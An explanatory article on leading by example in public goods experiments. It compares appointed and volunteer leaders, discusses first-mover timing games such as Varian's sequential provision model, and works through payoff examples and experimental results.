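# Volunteer and appointed leaders in public goods and timing games

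## What is a leader in a public goods experiment?

In experimental economics, leading by example means that one member of a group, the leader, contributes to a shared fund first. The other members, the followers, see the amount and then choose their own contributions. In the basic version of the experiment, the leader has no authority to give orders, cannot reward or punish anyone, and has no better information than the followers. The experiment therefore tests whether seeing one member make a sacrifice leads the others to contribute.

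Most experimenters appoint the leader, usually by lot, while a smaller number let players decide whether to go first. The literature calls appointed leaders exogenous and volunteer leaders endogenous. The difference matters because people outside the laboratory rarely choose leaders by lot. A country that cuts its emissions before its neighbours do has chosen to go first, and the neighbours know it. Eichenseer (2019), in *Leadership in Social Dilemmas*, starts with the Paris climate agreement, under which each country sets its own target, partly in the hope that one country's good example will lead others to do more.

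### The game and its payoffs

Nearly all of this research uses the linear public goods game. Each of N players receives an endowment of e tokens and splits it between a private account and a shared account. A token in the private account is worth one token to its owner. A token in the shared account pays m tokens to every member of the group, including those who gave nothing. The number m is the marginal return. If player i gives gᵢ tokens, that player earns

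payoffᵢ = e − gᵢ + m × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

The experimenter sets m below 1, so each token given returns less than a token to the giver, and a player who cares only about money gives nothing. But m is also above 1/N, so each token given returns more than a token to the group, and everybody would be better off if everybody gave everything.

Suppose four players have 20 tokens each and the marginal return is 0.4. If all four give nothing, each keeps 20. If all four give everything, the shared account holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one player gives everything and the others give nothing, the giver earns 0.4 × 20 = 8, while each of the others earns 20 + 8 = 28. For each token a player gives, that player loses 0.6 on balance and each of the other three gains 0.4.

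Letting one player move first does not change the outcome if all the players care only about their own earnings. The followers give nothing, whatever they see the leader give, because a token still returns only 0.4 to the person who gives it. The leader can predict this and so gives nothing either.

Real players do not behave like this because many of them are conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more. Free riders give nothing, whatever the others give. To tell them apart, experimenters commonly ask each player to fill in a table stating how much they would give for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. Eichenseer reports an online experiment of this kind with 232 US residents, using the same numbers as the example above. About 79% were classified as conditional cooperators and 14% as free riders. The same people also played a simpler two-player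 game in which each either sends or keeps, where the shares were 58% and 34%. Only about a third of those who behaved selfishly in the simpler game counted as free riders in the longer one. Eichenseer tentatively suggests that some people who misunderstand the longer task fill in the table as if they were cooperative. The true share of free riders is therefore uncertain, but conditional cooperators were the largest group on either measure, and a leader can influence how much others give only because such players are present.

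### When an extra token pays the leader back

Suppose the leader gives one token more, and each follower responds by adding r tokens on average. The shared account grows by the leader's token plus (N − 1)r from the followers, and the leader receives m for every token in it. The extra token therefore pays for itself if

m × (1 + (N − 1)r) > 1, which is the same as r > (1 − m) / (m(N − 1))

The break-even response is the value of r at which the two sides are equal. In the example, 0.4 × (1 + 3r) exceeds 1 once r exceeds 0.5, so the leader gains only if followers add, on average, more than half a token each for every extra token from the leader. Free riders count as zero in this average. The leader gains if two of the three followers match token for token and the other adds nothing, because r is then two thirds, but loses if only one matches, because r is then one third.

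The threshold depends heavily on the group size and marginal return the experimenter chooses. With four players and a marginal return of 0.8, it is about 0.08, so even a weak response makes leading profitable. With six players and a return of 0.2, it is 0.8. Whether leaders "do well" in an experiment therefore depends partly on these parameters.

r is easily confused with the matching rate, a simpler statistic that divides the followers' average gift by the leader's. Suppose each follower gives 6 tokens plus 0.4 of whatever the leader gives. If the leader gives 15, each follower gives 12, a matching rate of 80%, but r is only 0.4, which is below break-even. The leader earns 25.4 tokens and would have earned 27.2 by giving nothing, because the followers would still have given half as much. The matching rate measures how far followers fall short of the leader, but not what they would have given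 had the leader given less, which a self-interested leader needs to know.

A leader can gain by contributing and still earn less than everyone else in the group. Suppose followers give nothing if the leader gives nothing, and otherwise give 60% of the leader's amount. A leader who contributes all 20 tokens earns 22.4, compared with 20 from giving nothing, but each follower earns 30.4. Researchers call this shortfall the leader's curse.

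Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023), in *Leading-by-example*, offer a model of why anybody would put up with it. They simplify the game so that each player gives everything or nothing, and assume that players dislike earning less than others, with a strength α. Let x be the expected share of free riders. In the case where the conditional cooperators copy whatever the leader does, the leader is better off giving if

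x < (mN − 1) / (α + m(N − 1))

A leader who cares only about money has an α of zero. In the four-player example, this leader tolerates a free-rider share of up to one half, so at least half the followers must follow, which is again the break-even response. If α is 1, the leader tolerates a share of only about 27%. The condition does not depend on a player's discomfort at earning *more* than others. Within the model, then, a leader with no concern for the followers may give as much as a kind one if enough followers are expected to copy the gift, so a large first contribution is poor evidence of good character.

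The cleanest way to measure r is to ask each follower in advance how they would respond to every amount the leader might give, and then carry out the response that applies. Eichenseer compares several experiments that did this. In one with four players, the leader lost by giving when the marginal return was 0.4 and did best by giving everything when it was 0.8. In a two-player experiment with a return of 0.67, the leader did slightly better by giving nothing. In another four-player experiment with a return of 0.4, followers responded almost exactly at the break-even rate. So under the most common settings, a leader playing a single round for money is close to indifferent between giving and keeping the money.

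Estimates from repeated play vary more widely. Eichenseer lists responses of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.73 from three experiments, but how profitable each makes leading depends on the rest of the design. The 0.40 comes from a game with four players and a return of 0.4, where the leader needs a response of 0.5 to break even. The 0.55 comes from *Who are the voluntary leaders?* (Préget, Nguyen-Van and Willinger, 2012), where the return was 0.5 and a third of a token from each follower was enough.

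### What appointed leaders achieve

*Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), a meta-analysis that pools the results of many experiments, finds that having a leader raises contributions significantly and that followers give on average about 79% of what the leader gives. Leaders therefore gain less than followers, but they are usually no worse off than an average player in a game where everybody gives at once.

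Eisenkopf and Kölpin analysed individual decisions from 14 experiments and included only leaders whom the experimenter had chosen at random. They excluded volunteers because people who volunteer may differ from those who do not, which would mix the effect of having a leader with the effect of who the leader is. Eleven of the experiments also had control groups without a leader, which allows a comparison across 369 groups. Players in the control groups gave 37.9% of their endowment on average. Across all 14 experiments, appointed leaders gave 59.6% and their followers 47.8%. Having a leader raised the average contribution by 12.7 percentage points, or by 11.0 after adjusting for differences in game design.

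The ratio of 47.8 to 59.6 is 80%, very close to Eichenseer's 79%. This is only a partly independent check, because seven of the nine experiments in the 2019 version of Eichenseer's analysis are also in Eisenkopf and Kölpin's set.

With these averages, the leader in the 20-token example would earn about 24.3 tokens, each follower about 26.7, and a player in a control group about 24.5. These figures are only illustrative because the averages come from games of different sizes, but they fit Eichenseer's finding that nearly all of the benefit of having an appointed leader goes to the followers.

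Eisenkopf and Kölpin also estimate that a follower's gift rises by 0.68 to 0.71 tokens for each extra token from the leader. If the leader's gift causes all of this rise, the response is above break-even in most of the games they cover, and a leader's extra token would return about 1.2 tokens in the four-player example. But the same people play together for 10 to 20 rounds, and leaders tend to give what they expect their followers to give. Both gifts will therefore be high in a cooperative group and low in an uncooperative one, even if neither is causing the other at that moment. The estimate probably includes some of this correlation, which may be why it is higher than most of the responses that followers stated in advance. Repetition also works in the leader's favour, however, because a gift that raises contributions in later rounds is worth more than the one-round formula allows.

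Results varied around this average. In one experiment, contributions rose from 24% of the endowment without a leader to 50% with one, but in three of the eleven they were lower with a leader. Eichenseer's 2019 analysis put the overall effect at 0.38 standard deviations, a modest gain, and found little sign that the experiments differed by more than chance would produce. Eisenkopf and Kölpin report that contributions decay more slowly in groups with leaders, but that difference loses statistical significance if a single experiment is dropped. They also find that followers track the leader less closely in groups of six than in groups of three or four. However, experimenters often lower the marginal return when they enlarge the group, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

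### Four ways to let players volunteer

An experimenter who wants volunteer leaders has to decide what counts as volunteering, and what happens if several players volunteer or none do. Experiments have used four rules for this.

- The first player to act before a clock runs out becomes the leader. Rivas and Sutter (2008), in *The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments*, gave each group 60 seconds per round. Once a member contributed, the other three saw the amount and then gave simultaneously. If the time ran out, all four gave at once, as a leaderless group.
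- Every member says whether they are willing to lead, and a random draw picks one of these candidates. Arbak and Villeval used this rule, and the 2006 paper *Endogenous Leadership* describes a game of the same type. Unsuccessful candidates become followers.
- The experimenter picks one member at random, who may accept or decline. Haigner and Wakolbinger did this in *To lead or not to lead* (2010). A member who declines gives last, after seeing what the others have done.
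- Every volunteer leads. All those who step forward give in the opening stage, and the remaining members see their gifts before choosing.

These rules measure different things. The clock turns the experiment into a timing game, in which players choose when to act as well as how much to give. It records only the fastest volunteer, so someone who would have stepped forward after 20 seconds counts as a follower if another member moved after five. A player may also hold back in the hope that someone else will lead. The random draw reveals all the willing members, but an offer to lead is less of a commitment when there is a fair chance that it will not be taken up. When one member at a time gets the choice, that member has nobody else to wait for, so the answer is a clearer sign of willingness, but it covers only a quarter of a four-person group. If every volunteer leads, the experiment again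 shows every member's willingness, but followers may be responding to two or three contributions together, so researchers cannot measure the influence of a single leader.

### Why the comparison with appointed leaders is hard

If groups with volunteer leaders contribute more or less than groups with appointed leaders, the difference is hard to interpret because the groups differ in several ways at once. Volunteers are not a random sample of players, and if they are more generous, their groups will contribute more for that reason alone. This is a selection effect, a difference caused by who takes the role rather than by the role itself. Followers also know that a volunteer chose to go first, and they may respond to that choice as well as to the contribution. Groups that rely on volunteers sometimes have no leader, and the role can pass between members from round to round, whereas an appointed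 leader often keeps it throughout.

To deal with the last of these problems, Rivas and Sutter ran 17 groups under the clock rule, numbered the members of each from 1 to 4, and recorded who led in every round. They then imposed the record on new groups. If member 3 had volunteered in round five, member 3 of the matched group had to lead in round five. (There were only 14 matched groups because some participants failed to turn up.) The two sets therefore had leaders equally often, and the role changed hands in the same pattern. They later published the comparison in *The benefits of voluntary leadership in experimental public goods games* (2011) as a test of voluntary against enforced leadership.

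The design cannot equalise who leads or when they lead. Member 3 in the matched group is a different person, who may not have wanted to lead. A volunteer can choose to lead when the last round went well, or when cooperation seems about to collapse, while the imposed leader's turn comes regardless of how that group is doing. Any difference between the two sets of groups could reflect more generous leaders, better-timed leadership, or followers' regard for someone who chose the job.

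The choice of appointed leader also matters. Groups with the imposed pattern gave 35% of their endowment on average, compared with 40% in the control groups. Those control groups came from an earlier experiment by Güth and colleagues, which also included groups that kept one appointed leader throughout, with the same group size, endowment and marginal return. Those groups gave 52%. Volunteer-led groups that averaged 45% would therefore give more than groups with the imposed pattern but less than groups with a fixed appointed leader.

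Changing leaders from round to round may explain part of that gap. Eisenkopf and Kölpin found that groups with changing leaders contribute roughly 12 to 19 percentage points less than groups with a fixed leader, and Eichenseer also finds that frequent change makes leadership less effective. But Güth and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared fixed and changing leaders directly. Some of these comparisons have only 14 groups on each side, so chance could explain a fair amount of the variation in results.

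## When players can choose when to move, who goes first?

Rivas and Sutter's clock rule creates a timing game. Economists first developed the theory of such games for competing firms, which often gain by going first. In some public goods games, the first mover also profits, by committing to give little. Volunteering to go first in those games is not generous, even though leading a public goods experiment looks like giving money away in the hope that others will follow.

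### Two timing games for competing firms

In *Endogenous timing in duopoly games*, Hamilton and Slutsky (1990) studied two versions of a game in which two firms can each act in one of two periods. With observable delay, each firm announces the period in which it will act, and both firms learn the announcements before choosing their actions in the announced order. With action commitment, a firm can go early only by choosing its action in the first period, without knowing whether its rival will wait. A firm that waits sees what happened in the first period before it chooses.

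Two firms make the same product and choose how much to produce. On each unit sold, a firm earns 24 minus the two firms' total output. If they choose at the same time, each produces 8 in equilibrium, meaning that neither would gain by changing its output alone. Each firm then earns 8 per unit, or 64 in total. If one firm can commit to its output first, it does best by producing 12. The other firm then does best by cutting back to 6. Both now earn 6 per unit, so the leader earns 72 in total and the follower earns 36.

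With observable delay, both firms announce the first period. If the rival announces the second period, a firm earns 72 by going early and 64 by also going late. If the rival announces the first period, a firm earns 64 by going early and 36 by going late. Going early is better either way, so the firms choose at the same time and neither leads.

The action commitment game has three equilibria in which the firms do not randomise. Both firms may produce 8 early, or either firm may produce 12 early while the other waits. Huck and Rey Biel (2005), in *Endogenous leadership in teams*, adapt this game to teamwork and discard the equilibrium in which both move early, because waiting is never worse than committing to the simultaneous choice and is sometimes better. A firm that waits can still produce 8 if its rival has produced 8 or has also waited, and it can adjust otherwise. The theory therefore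 predicts that one firm will lead, but not which one when the firms are identical. If both try to lead, they produce 24 units in total, the margin is zero and neither earns anything.

The result for observable delay depends on players doing worse when they follow than when they move at the same time, as firms that choose quantities do. Firms that set prices for similar but not identical products usually prefer to follow, because the follower can undercut the leader slightly. The same game then predicts that one firm will go first.

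Each version resembles one of the rules for volunteering. The clock works like action commitment, because a player can volunteer only by contributing. Asking members, before anyone contributes, whether they are willing to lead is closer to observable delay.

### How a first mover can gain by giving little

In *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (1990; revised version published in 1994), Varian applied first-mover logic to gifts. In the linear public goods game, a token in the shared account returns the same amount however many tokens are already there, so a selfish follower gives nothing whatever the leader does. Varian assumed instead that each extra token is worth less than the last. A selfish follower may then give a lot if the account is empty, and less if someone else has already contributed.

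In one of Varian's examples, a player's payoff takes the form

payoff = w − g + a ln(G)

where w is the player's endowment, g is the player's own gift, G is the total given by both players, and a measures how much the player values the public good. One more token raises the last term by about a/G and costs 1. A player therefore wants to add tokens until G equals a, and adds nothing if the total is already above that.

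Suppose Ann has an a of 12, Ben has an a of 10, and both have 20 tokens. If they move at the same time, Ann gives 12 and Ben gives nothing. Ben wants a total of 10, which Ann's contribution already exceeds, while Ann has nobody to rely on. Ann earns 20 − 12 + 12 ln(12) = 37.8, and Ben earns 20 + 10 ln(12) = 44.8.

If Ann moves first, any gift of up to 10 tokens only replaces what Ben would have given, so her choice is between giving nothing and giving 12. If she gives nothing, Ben gives 10. Ann then earns 20 + 12 ln(10), or 47.6, and Ben earns 33.0. Compared with when they moved together, Ann gains 9.8, Ben loses 11.8, and the total given falls from 12 to 10. Ann could not have achieved this when they moved together by threatening to give nothing, because Ben had no reason to believe her.

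The harm arises only when the player who values the good more goes first and the two players' values are fairly close. If Ben moves first, he gives nothing and Ann gives 12, as when they move together. Varian shows that the player with the higher a prefers to supply the whole amount if the other player's a is less than about 37% as large. If Ben's a were 4, Ann would give 12 even if she moved first, because the total would otherwise be only 4. With more general preferences, the total is still never higher when the players move in sequence than when they move together.

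Ben would pay up to 11.8 for the right to go first, while Ann would pay only up to 9.8, even though she cares more about the good. Going first gives each a chance to free ride on the other, and Ann is the better person to free ride on. An auction would therefore put Ben first and keep the total at 12, a selection effect that helps the group but has nothing to do with generosity.

Even 12 is far below 22, the total that would maximise the pair's combined earnings. Varian shows that the players could reach 22 by committing to subsidies instead of gifts. Suppose that before anyone gives, each player names the share of the other's gift that they will pay. In equilibrium, Ann pays 55% of whatever Ben gives and Ben pays 45% of whatever Ann gives. With these subsidies, both players want a total of 22. So commitment in this model is harmful when a player can commit to a low gift, but helpful when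 players can commit only to subsidising each other's gifts.

### The timing rule changes the prediction

In *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, Nosenzo and Sefton (2009) combined Varian's game with each of Hamilton and Slutsky's timing games. They showed that the harmful order should emerge under action commitment but not under observable delay. Ann and Ben's payoffs show why.

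With observable delay, Ben ends up with 33.0 only if Ann goes early and he goes late. He can rule this out by announcing the first period, and he loses nothing by doing so. The total is then 12 whichever period Ann announces.

Under action commitment, Ben cannot protect himself this way, because going early means fixing his gift without knowing what Ann is doing. If Ann waits, Ben earns 44.8 whether he commits to giving nothing or waits too. If Ann has already committed to giving nothing and Ben does the same, nobody provides the good. So Ben waits. Ann expects this and commits to giving nothing, and Ben has to supply the 10 tokens.

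A small change in the rules for volunteering can therefore make a harmless game harmful, at least among players who care only about their own payoffs.

### When early effort raises the effort of others

Huck and Rey Biel reached a much more favourable conclusion about going first by changing what the players care about. In their model, two people work on a joint project, share the output equally and dislike working much more or much less than their partner. Person i's payoff is

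payoffᵢ = k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ − xᵢ²/2 − (bᵢ/2)(xᵢ − xⱼ)²

where x is effort, k is productivity, and b measures the dislike of unequal effort. The first two terms are person i's half of the output, and the third is the cost of effort. A person with a positive b works harder when the partner works harder, even though this earns them less money.

When k and b are 1 for both people and they choose at the same time, each puts in an effort of 1 and gets a payoff of 1.5. If one goes first, the follower's best reply is halfway between 1 and the leader's effort. The leader knows this and raises effort to 1.4, and the follower responds with 1.2. Output rises from 4 to 5.2, the leader's payoff rises to 1.60, and the follower's rises to 1.86. Both people are better off when one leads, but each would rather follow.

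When the two players can choose when to move under action commitment, the model again predicts that one will lead and the other will follow. Unlike Ann, who committed to a low gift, the leader here commits to a high effort because that makes the partner work harder.

Huck and Rey Biel also conclude that if two people are equally productive, the one who cares less about matching the other should lead, because leadership works through the follower's wish to match. They also conclude that the less productive person should lead, but their model does not support this when both people dislike unequal effort equally. For example, if their productivities are 1 and 2 and the strength of that dislike, b, is 1, output is 9.3 when they move together and 12 when they move in sequence, whoever goes first.

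The person whose leadership would help most may not be the one who goes first. Huck and Rey Biel consider a case in which neither person knows whether the other cares about unequal effort. In one equilibrium, those who care go first and those who do not care wait. Leadership then achieves nothing, because the followers are the people who do not respond to an example. Output would be higher if those who do not care went first and those who care waited, but this is not an equilibrium, because a person who cares would go first in the hope of influencing a partner who also cares.

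### Duopoly experiments

Huck, Müller and Normann's *To Commit or Not to Commit* (2002) tested the action commitment game with players acting as firms that chose quantities. The theory predicts that one firm will lead and the other will wait. According to Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund's *After you* (2005), both firms moved early in most cases and so chose at the same time. When one firm did lead, followers were more likely to punish an exploitative leader if the order resulted from the players' own choices than if the experimenter had imposed it.

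This punishment costs the follower little. In the example above, a follower who sees the leader produce 12 earns the most, 36, by producing 6. Producing 8 instead lowers the follower's profit to 32 and the leader's from 72 to 48, which is less than the 64 the leader would have earned if both had moved at the same time. A player who expects this kind of response has good reason not to lead.

In *Playing Cournot although they shouldn't* (2005), Fonseca, Huck and Normann found that players tended towards the simultaneous outcome even when one firm had lower costs, which might have made it the obvious leader. Fonseca, Müller and Normann then tested observable delay in *Endogenous timing in duopoly* (2006). The theory predicts that both firms will announce the first period, but a substantial share of players chose the second.

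In one game, players moved early together when the theory predicted that one of them would wait, and in the other, some waited when it predicted that both would move early. Santos-Pinto (2008), in *Making sense of the experimental evidence on endogenous timing in duopoly markets*, suggested that a dislike of unequal payoffs explains much of this. Among players with such preferences, several simultaneous outcomes can be equilibria, and a follower's best reply to a leader's large output can be a large output of their own. Leading is then much less attractive, because it is profitable only if the follower produces less in response.

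### Experiments on Varian's game

In *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) had pairs play Varian's game and imposed the order of moves rather than letting players choose it. A later version of the paper describes two sets of payoffs. In one of them, players contributed less in total when they moved in sequence, as Varian predicted. But first movers did not gain the predicted advantage, because they gave more than the theory predicts and second movers punished low first gifts by giving less than was in their own interest.

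Ben has the same option. If Ann gives nothing, he can give 4.4 tokens instead of 10. This lowers his payoff by about 2.6 and eliminates the 9.8 that Ann gained by going first. A smaller protest, giving 8, lowers Ben's payoff by only 0.2 and Ann's by 2.7.

Nosenzo and Sefton then let players choose their timing, some under observable delay and others under action commitment. The theory makes opposite predictions for the two games, but players behaved similarly in both. The harmful order reduced contributions when it occurred, but this was rare. Players who could have committed to a low gift mostly avoided committing to anything. In their 2010 revision, they show that the predictions also depend on how much players care about unequal payoffs, and they again report that players tended to delay.

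They conclude that the opportunity to commit may be less damaging to public goods than economists had thought. This seems right for the setting they studied, but the players may have had several reasons to wait. Some may have been reluctant to exploit a partner, others may have feared retaliation, and others may have wanted to see what the partner did. The delay looks the same in each case, but the reasons matter for predicting what would happen with higher stakes, or with a follower who could not afford to punish.

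Evidence on whether players time their gifts as the theory predicts is otherwise thin. In *Endogenous Timing and Income Inequality in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, Itaya, Mizushima and Kurosaka (2018) added differences in income to Hamilton and Slutsky's model of timing. In their working paper, the laboratory results fitted the predictions about how much people would give but not when. In the abstract of the version published in 2023, they list different results, including that simultaneous giving becomes more likely as incomes become more equal, and describe them as experimentally confirmed. Given this change, the experiment is weak support for the theory of timing.

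### Letting an informed donor go first

Players were far more willing to move in sequence in the experiment by Potters and colleagues, who studied a situation in which only one of two donors knows how good a cause is. Each player could keep 40 pence or contribute it. A contribution paid each player 0, 30 or 60 pence, with roughly equal chances, and only the informed player learned which amount applied in that round.

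When the return is 30 pence, a contribution loses the giver 10 pence but earns the pair 60 pence in total, so both players are better off if both contribute. An uninformed player who has to guess should keep the money, because the average return is only about 30 pence. Seeing the informed player contribute suggests that the return is not zero, and the average of the two remaining possibilities is about 44 pence. That is more than the 40 pence from keeping the money, so following is in the follower's own interest, even without any wish to reciprocate. The informed player gains by contributing at 30 pence if doing so raises the other player's chance of contributing by about 33 percentage points or more.

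Potters and colleagues ran 12 sessions with 144 students in all, who played 18 rounds with changing partners. In four sessions, each pair began every round by voting on whether to show the informed player's choice to the other player. They voted before the informed player learned the return, and both had to agree. Of the 432 pairs, 81% chose to move in sequence.

Going first worked almost as well as the theory predicts. When the informed player contributed, 85% of the uninformed players did too, compared with 4% when the informed player did not. At a return of 30 pence, informed players contributed 80% of the time if the other player could see their choice and 7% of the time if not. In pairs that moved in sequence, the informed player earned about 67 pence on average and the uninformed player about 71 pence, compared with 53 and 54 pence in the other pairs.

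All of the remaining pairs moved together because the players disagreed. Nearly all uninformed players (99%) voted to see the first choice, but only 82% of informed players voted to reveal it. Refusing was a mistake on average, but informed players who refused at some point in the second half had seen slightly fewer of their earlier contributions followed (79%, compared with 87% for those who always voted in favour).

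In the other eight sessions, Potters and colleagues imposed the order. When they imposed sequential moves, 81% of uninformed players contributed after the informed player did, and informed players contributed 75% of the time at a return of 30 pence. Both rates were slightly lower than in pairs that chose the order themselves, but the differences were not statistically significant. The gap was larger for pairs that failed to agree on an order. At a return of 60 pence, where contributing pays for itself, only 69% of informed players in these pairs contributed, compared with 98% of those the experimenter had made move at the same time as their partner.

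This second gap could be a selection effect, since informed players who vote to hide their choice may be less cooperative to begin with, or it could reflect irritation at the disagreement. Imposing the sequence on everyone produced higher contributions than letting pairs vote, because the gain from having no failed votes outweighed the small loss from removing the choice. But with only four sessions of each type, the experiment could not detect modest differences between a chosen leader and an imposed one.

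Potters and colleagues offer two reasons why their players accepted sequential moves much more readily than the duopolists did. First, only one player in their game could lead, whereas either firm in a duopoly can, which creates a coordination problem. Second, in theory the leader and follower in their game earn the same, whereas the leading firm in a duopoly earns more than its rival. They advise caution about the comparison because the games are so different.

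Having more to contribute, like knowing more, can make one player the natural person to go first. In *Should Star Performers Lead or Anchor Their Teams?*, Corazzini, Cotton and Longo (2025) studied groups in which one member, the star, had 76 tokens and the other three had 48 each. There were 12 projects, and each needed at least 132 tokens to succeed. The experimenters decided whether the star moved first, last or at the same time as the others. Going first helped most when the other three had no single favourite project, because the star's gift then showed everyone where to contribute. When the three did share a favourite, the star was more useful going last and filling any shortfall.

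In theory, the first mover in this game can give little and leave others to contribute the rest. Corazzini and colleagues found that neither the star nor the other members fully exploited this advantage, just as most people did not in the experiments on Varian's game. The star contributed a larger but not excessive share whatever the order of moves. But the players could not choose their timing, so the experiment shows how useful a leader can be but not who would volunteer.

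### Leading in an investment game

Kleine, Königstein and Rozsnyói let players choose when to move in *Voluntary Leadership and Asymmetric Endowments in the Investment Game* (2018). The first player sends between 0 and 10 points to the second, who then sends between 0 and 10 points back. The experimenters triple every point sent in either direction. Both players can gain a lot, but a selfish second player sends nothing back, so the first player takes all the risk.

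In each of 236 pairs, one player decided whether to go first or make the other player do so. In some pairs both players started with 10 points, while in others one had 50 and the other 10. Most players preferred the safer position. The table shows their choices and the average earnings calculated from the amounts the players sent.

| Player choosing the order | Chose to lead | Average earnings if leading | Average earnings if following |
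|---|---|---|---|
| Same endowment as partner | 16 of 80 (20%) | 25.1 | 25.3 |
| Richer than partner | 39 of 96 (41%) | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Poorer than partner | 14 of 60 (23%) | 21.5 | 24.4 |

Rich players volunteered about twice as often as players with equal endowments, a highly significant difference. Risking 10 points matters less to someone who has 50. In all three groups, players who led earned slightly less on average than those who made the other player go first, but players chose their own roles, so the two sets may differ in other ways.

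Volunteering seems to have made the most difference when players had equal endowments. These volunteers sent 9.1 points on average and received 8.1 back (before tripling). When the experimenters imposed the order, leaders sent 5.4 and received 4.1. Much of the larger return reflects the larger amount sent, since followers returned roughly 90% in both cases. But in a regression that holds the amount sent constant, Kleine and colleagues estimate that imposed leaders with equal endowments received about 2.6 points less than volunteers. This comparison includes only 16 volunteers.

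Rich players gained little from having volunteered. Rich volunteers sent 6.8 points and received 5.0, while rich players whom the experimenters made go first sent 6.7 and received 4.2. Followers may see less merit in volunteering when the volunteer can easily afford it. But a poor follower also has less to send back, or more reason to keep it, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

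### Is going first a grab for advantage or a sacrifice?

One can tell these games apart by comparing what each player earns when one leads with what each earns when they move together.

| Game | Moving together | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duopoly with quantities | 64 each | 72 | 36 |
| Varian's game, Ann leading | Ann 37.8, Ben 44.8 | 47.6 | 33.0 |
| Teamwork with a dislike of unequal effort | 1.50 each | 1.60 | 1.86 |
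| Informed donor, observed earnings in pence | 53 and 54 | 67 | 71 |
| Linear public goods game, followers giving 60% of the leader's 20 tokens | 20 each if nobody gives | 22.4 | 30.4 |

In the duopoly and in Varian's game, the leader gains at the follower's expense. In the other three games both players gain, and the follower gains more. The difference comes from what a leader has to do to get a helpful response. The leading firm has to produce more to make its rival produce less, which hurts the rival, and Ann has to give less to make Ben give more, which hurts Ben. But in Huck and Rey Biel's team, the leader has to work harder to make a partner work harder, and this benefits the partner.

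Bargaining is an extreme case of the first kind. In the ultimatum game that Chlass and Miettinen use to study early commitment, one side proposes how to split a sum and the other sets the lowest share it will accept. When both sides know all the payoffs, committing early to a tough demand can typically change only how they divide the money.

If leading gives a player an advantage, both players want to go first, and both may commit themselves. Two firms that each produce 12 then earn nothing, and two donors who each commit to giving nothing end up with no public good. If leading is a sacrifice, both players would rather follow, and neither may start. The linear public goods game is mostly of this second kind.

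Which kind of game people are playing depends on the followers' attitudes as well as the payoffs. In Varian's game, a player gains by moving first and giving little only if followers make up for the low gift. If they respond by giving little themselves, as some did in the experiment by Gächter and colleagues, the first mover has a reason to give more. In the linear game, by contrast, a generous first gift benefits the first mover only if enough of the followers are conditional cooperators.

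Players held back in both kinds of experiment, so reluctance to go first is hard to interpret on its own. Someone who waits in the investment game is avoiding a risk, but someone who waits in Varian's game may be passing up a chance to exploit another player. Going first is just as ambiguous unless we know what the first mover has committed to. If a government announces a weak climate target before its neighbours set theirs, and they then feel obliged to do more, it has exploited them as Ann exploited Ben.

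## Who volunteers to lead, and what does it cost them?

Some people volunteer to lead in the linear public goods game even though leaders tend to earn less than their followers, a pattern called the leader's curse. Any selection effect in comparisons between volunteer and appointed leaders depends on who volunteers.

### How many players offer to lead

The fullest evidence comes from *Voluntary leadership* (Arbak and Villeval, 2011), an experiment with 141 engineering and business students in Lyon. They played in groups of three for 30 periods, and the computer formed new groups before every period, so nobody could build a reputation. Each player had 20 tokens per period, and the marginal return was 0.5.

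Players volunteered under the random-draw rule described earlier. When they offered to lead, they also stated how much they would give. Candidates who lost the draw could revise this amount, which the rest of the group never saw.

Arbak and Villeval divided the 30 periods into three blocks of ten. Some blocks used only these basic rules. In others, players also saw each group member's sex and a coloured circle showing whether that person had given more than average to charity before the game. In a third kind of block, the computer appointed the leader at random.

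Players offered to lead 25% of the time under the basic rules and 27% of the time when they could see the circles. Under the basic rules, the share fell from 33% in the first ten periods to 18% in the last ten. Because each group had three players, the 25% rate was enough to give 57% of groups a leader.

The share of players who volunteer depends heavily on the rules for volunteering. Xu, Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *How to Select the Leader in a One-Shot Public Goods Game*, compared three rules, with 32 students at Tsinghua University in Beijing under each. They played in groups of four that changed every period, with a marginal return of 0.4. When the computer drew one leader from among the candidates, as in Lyon, players volunteered 26% of the time. When every volunteer led, the share was 17.5%. When the computer picked one player and asked only that person, 49% of those asked agreed.

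The last figure suggests that about half of players will lead if it is up to them alone, and that some of them hold back when somebody else might lead. A longer commitment also seems to discourage people. Xu and colleagues attribute the low number of volunteers in an earlier experiment by Dannenberg to a rule that made volunteers lead for the whole game.

Leaders were much more common in the experiment by Préget and colleagues, who used the 60-second clock and kept the same four players together for 20 rounds. Someone volunteered in 191 of 200 rounds, within ten seconds on average.

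### What leaders give up

Under the basic rules in Lyon, candidates offered about 12 tokens on average and followers gave 5.5 each. The table shows the resulting earnings, along with earnings under two of the Beijing rules and in the clock experiment. Arbak and Villeval report the Lyon earnings directly, and the other rows are calculated from the average gifts in each experiment.

| Experiment | Leader | Follower | Member of a leaderless group |
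|---|---|---|---|
| Arbak and Villeval, basic rules | 19.5 | 25.8 | 20.8 |
| Xu and colleagues, leader drawn from candidates | 19.3 | 26.2 | 21.0 |
| Xu and colleagues, one player asked | 21.4 | 28.4 | 22.3 |
| Préget and colleagues, clock rule | 24.4 | 30.0 | 21.4 |

Leaders earned roughly 6 or 7 tokens less than their followers in every case. In Lyon and Beijing, they also earned slightly less than members of leaderless groups. They earned more than members of leaderless groups only under the clock rule, by about 3 tokens. That experiment had larger groups than Lyon and a higher return than Beijing, and its players stayed together, so setting a good example could increase a leader's earnings in later rounds.

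A player who does not volunteer may still have a leader, because someone else in the group may volunteer. If the other two players in a Lyon group each volunteer a quarter of the time, independently of each other, the chance that at least one of them volunteers is about 44%. Not volunteering is then worth about 23 tokens on average, compared with 19.5 for leading. The difference of 3.5 tokens was worth about 4 euro cents, so the Lyon volunteers made small sacrifices, though some made them repeatedly. A generous player loses even less by leading, because they would also give a good deal as a follower.

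Leading became more expensive as the game went on. With three players and a return of 0.5, a leader finishes with more than the original 20 tokens only if the two followers together give more than the leader does. On average, the two followers together gave 1.25 times as much as the leader in the first ten periods and 0.75 times as much in the last ten.

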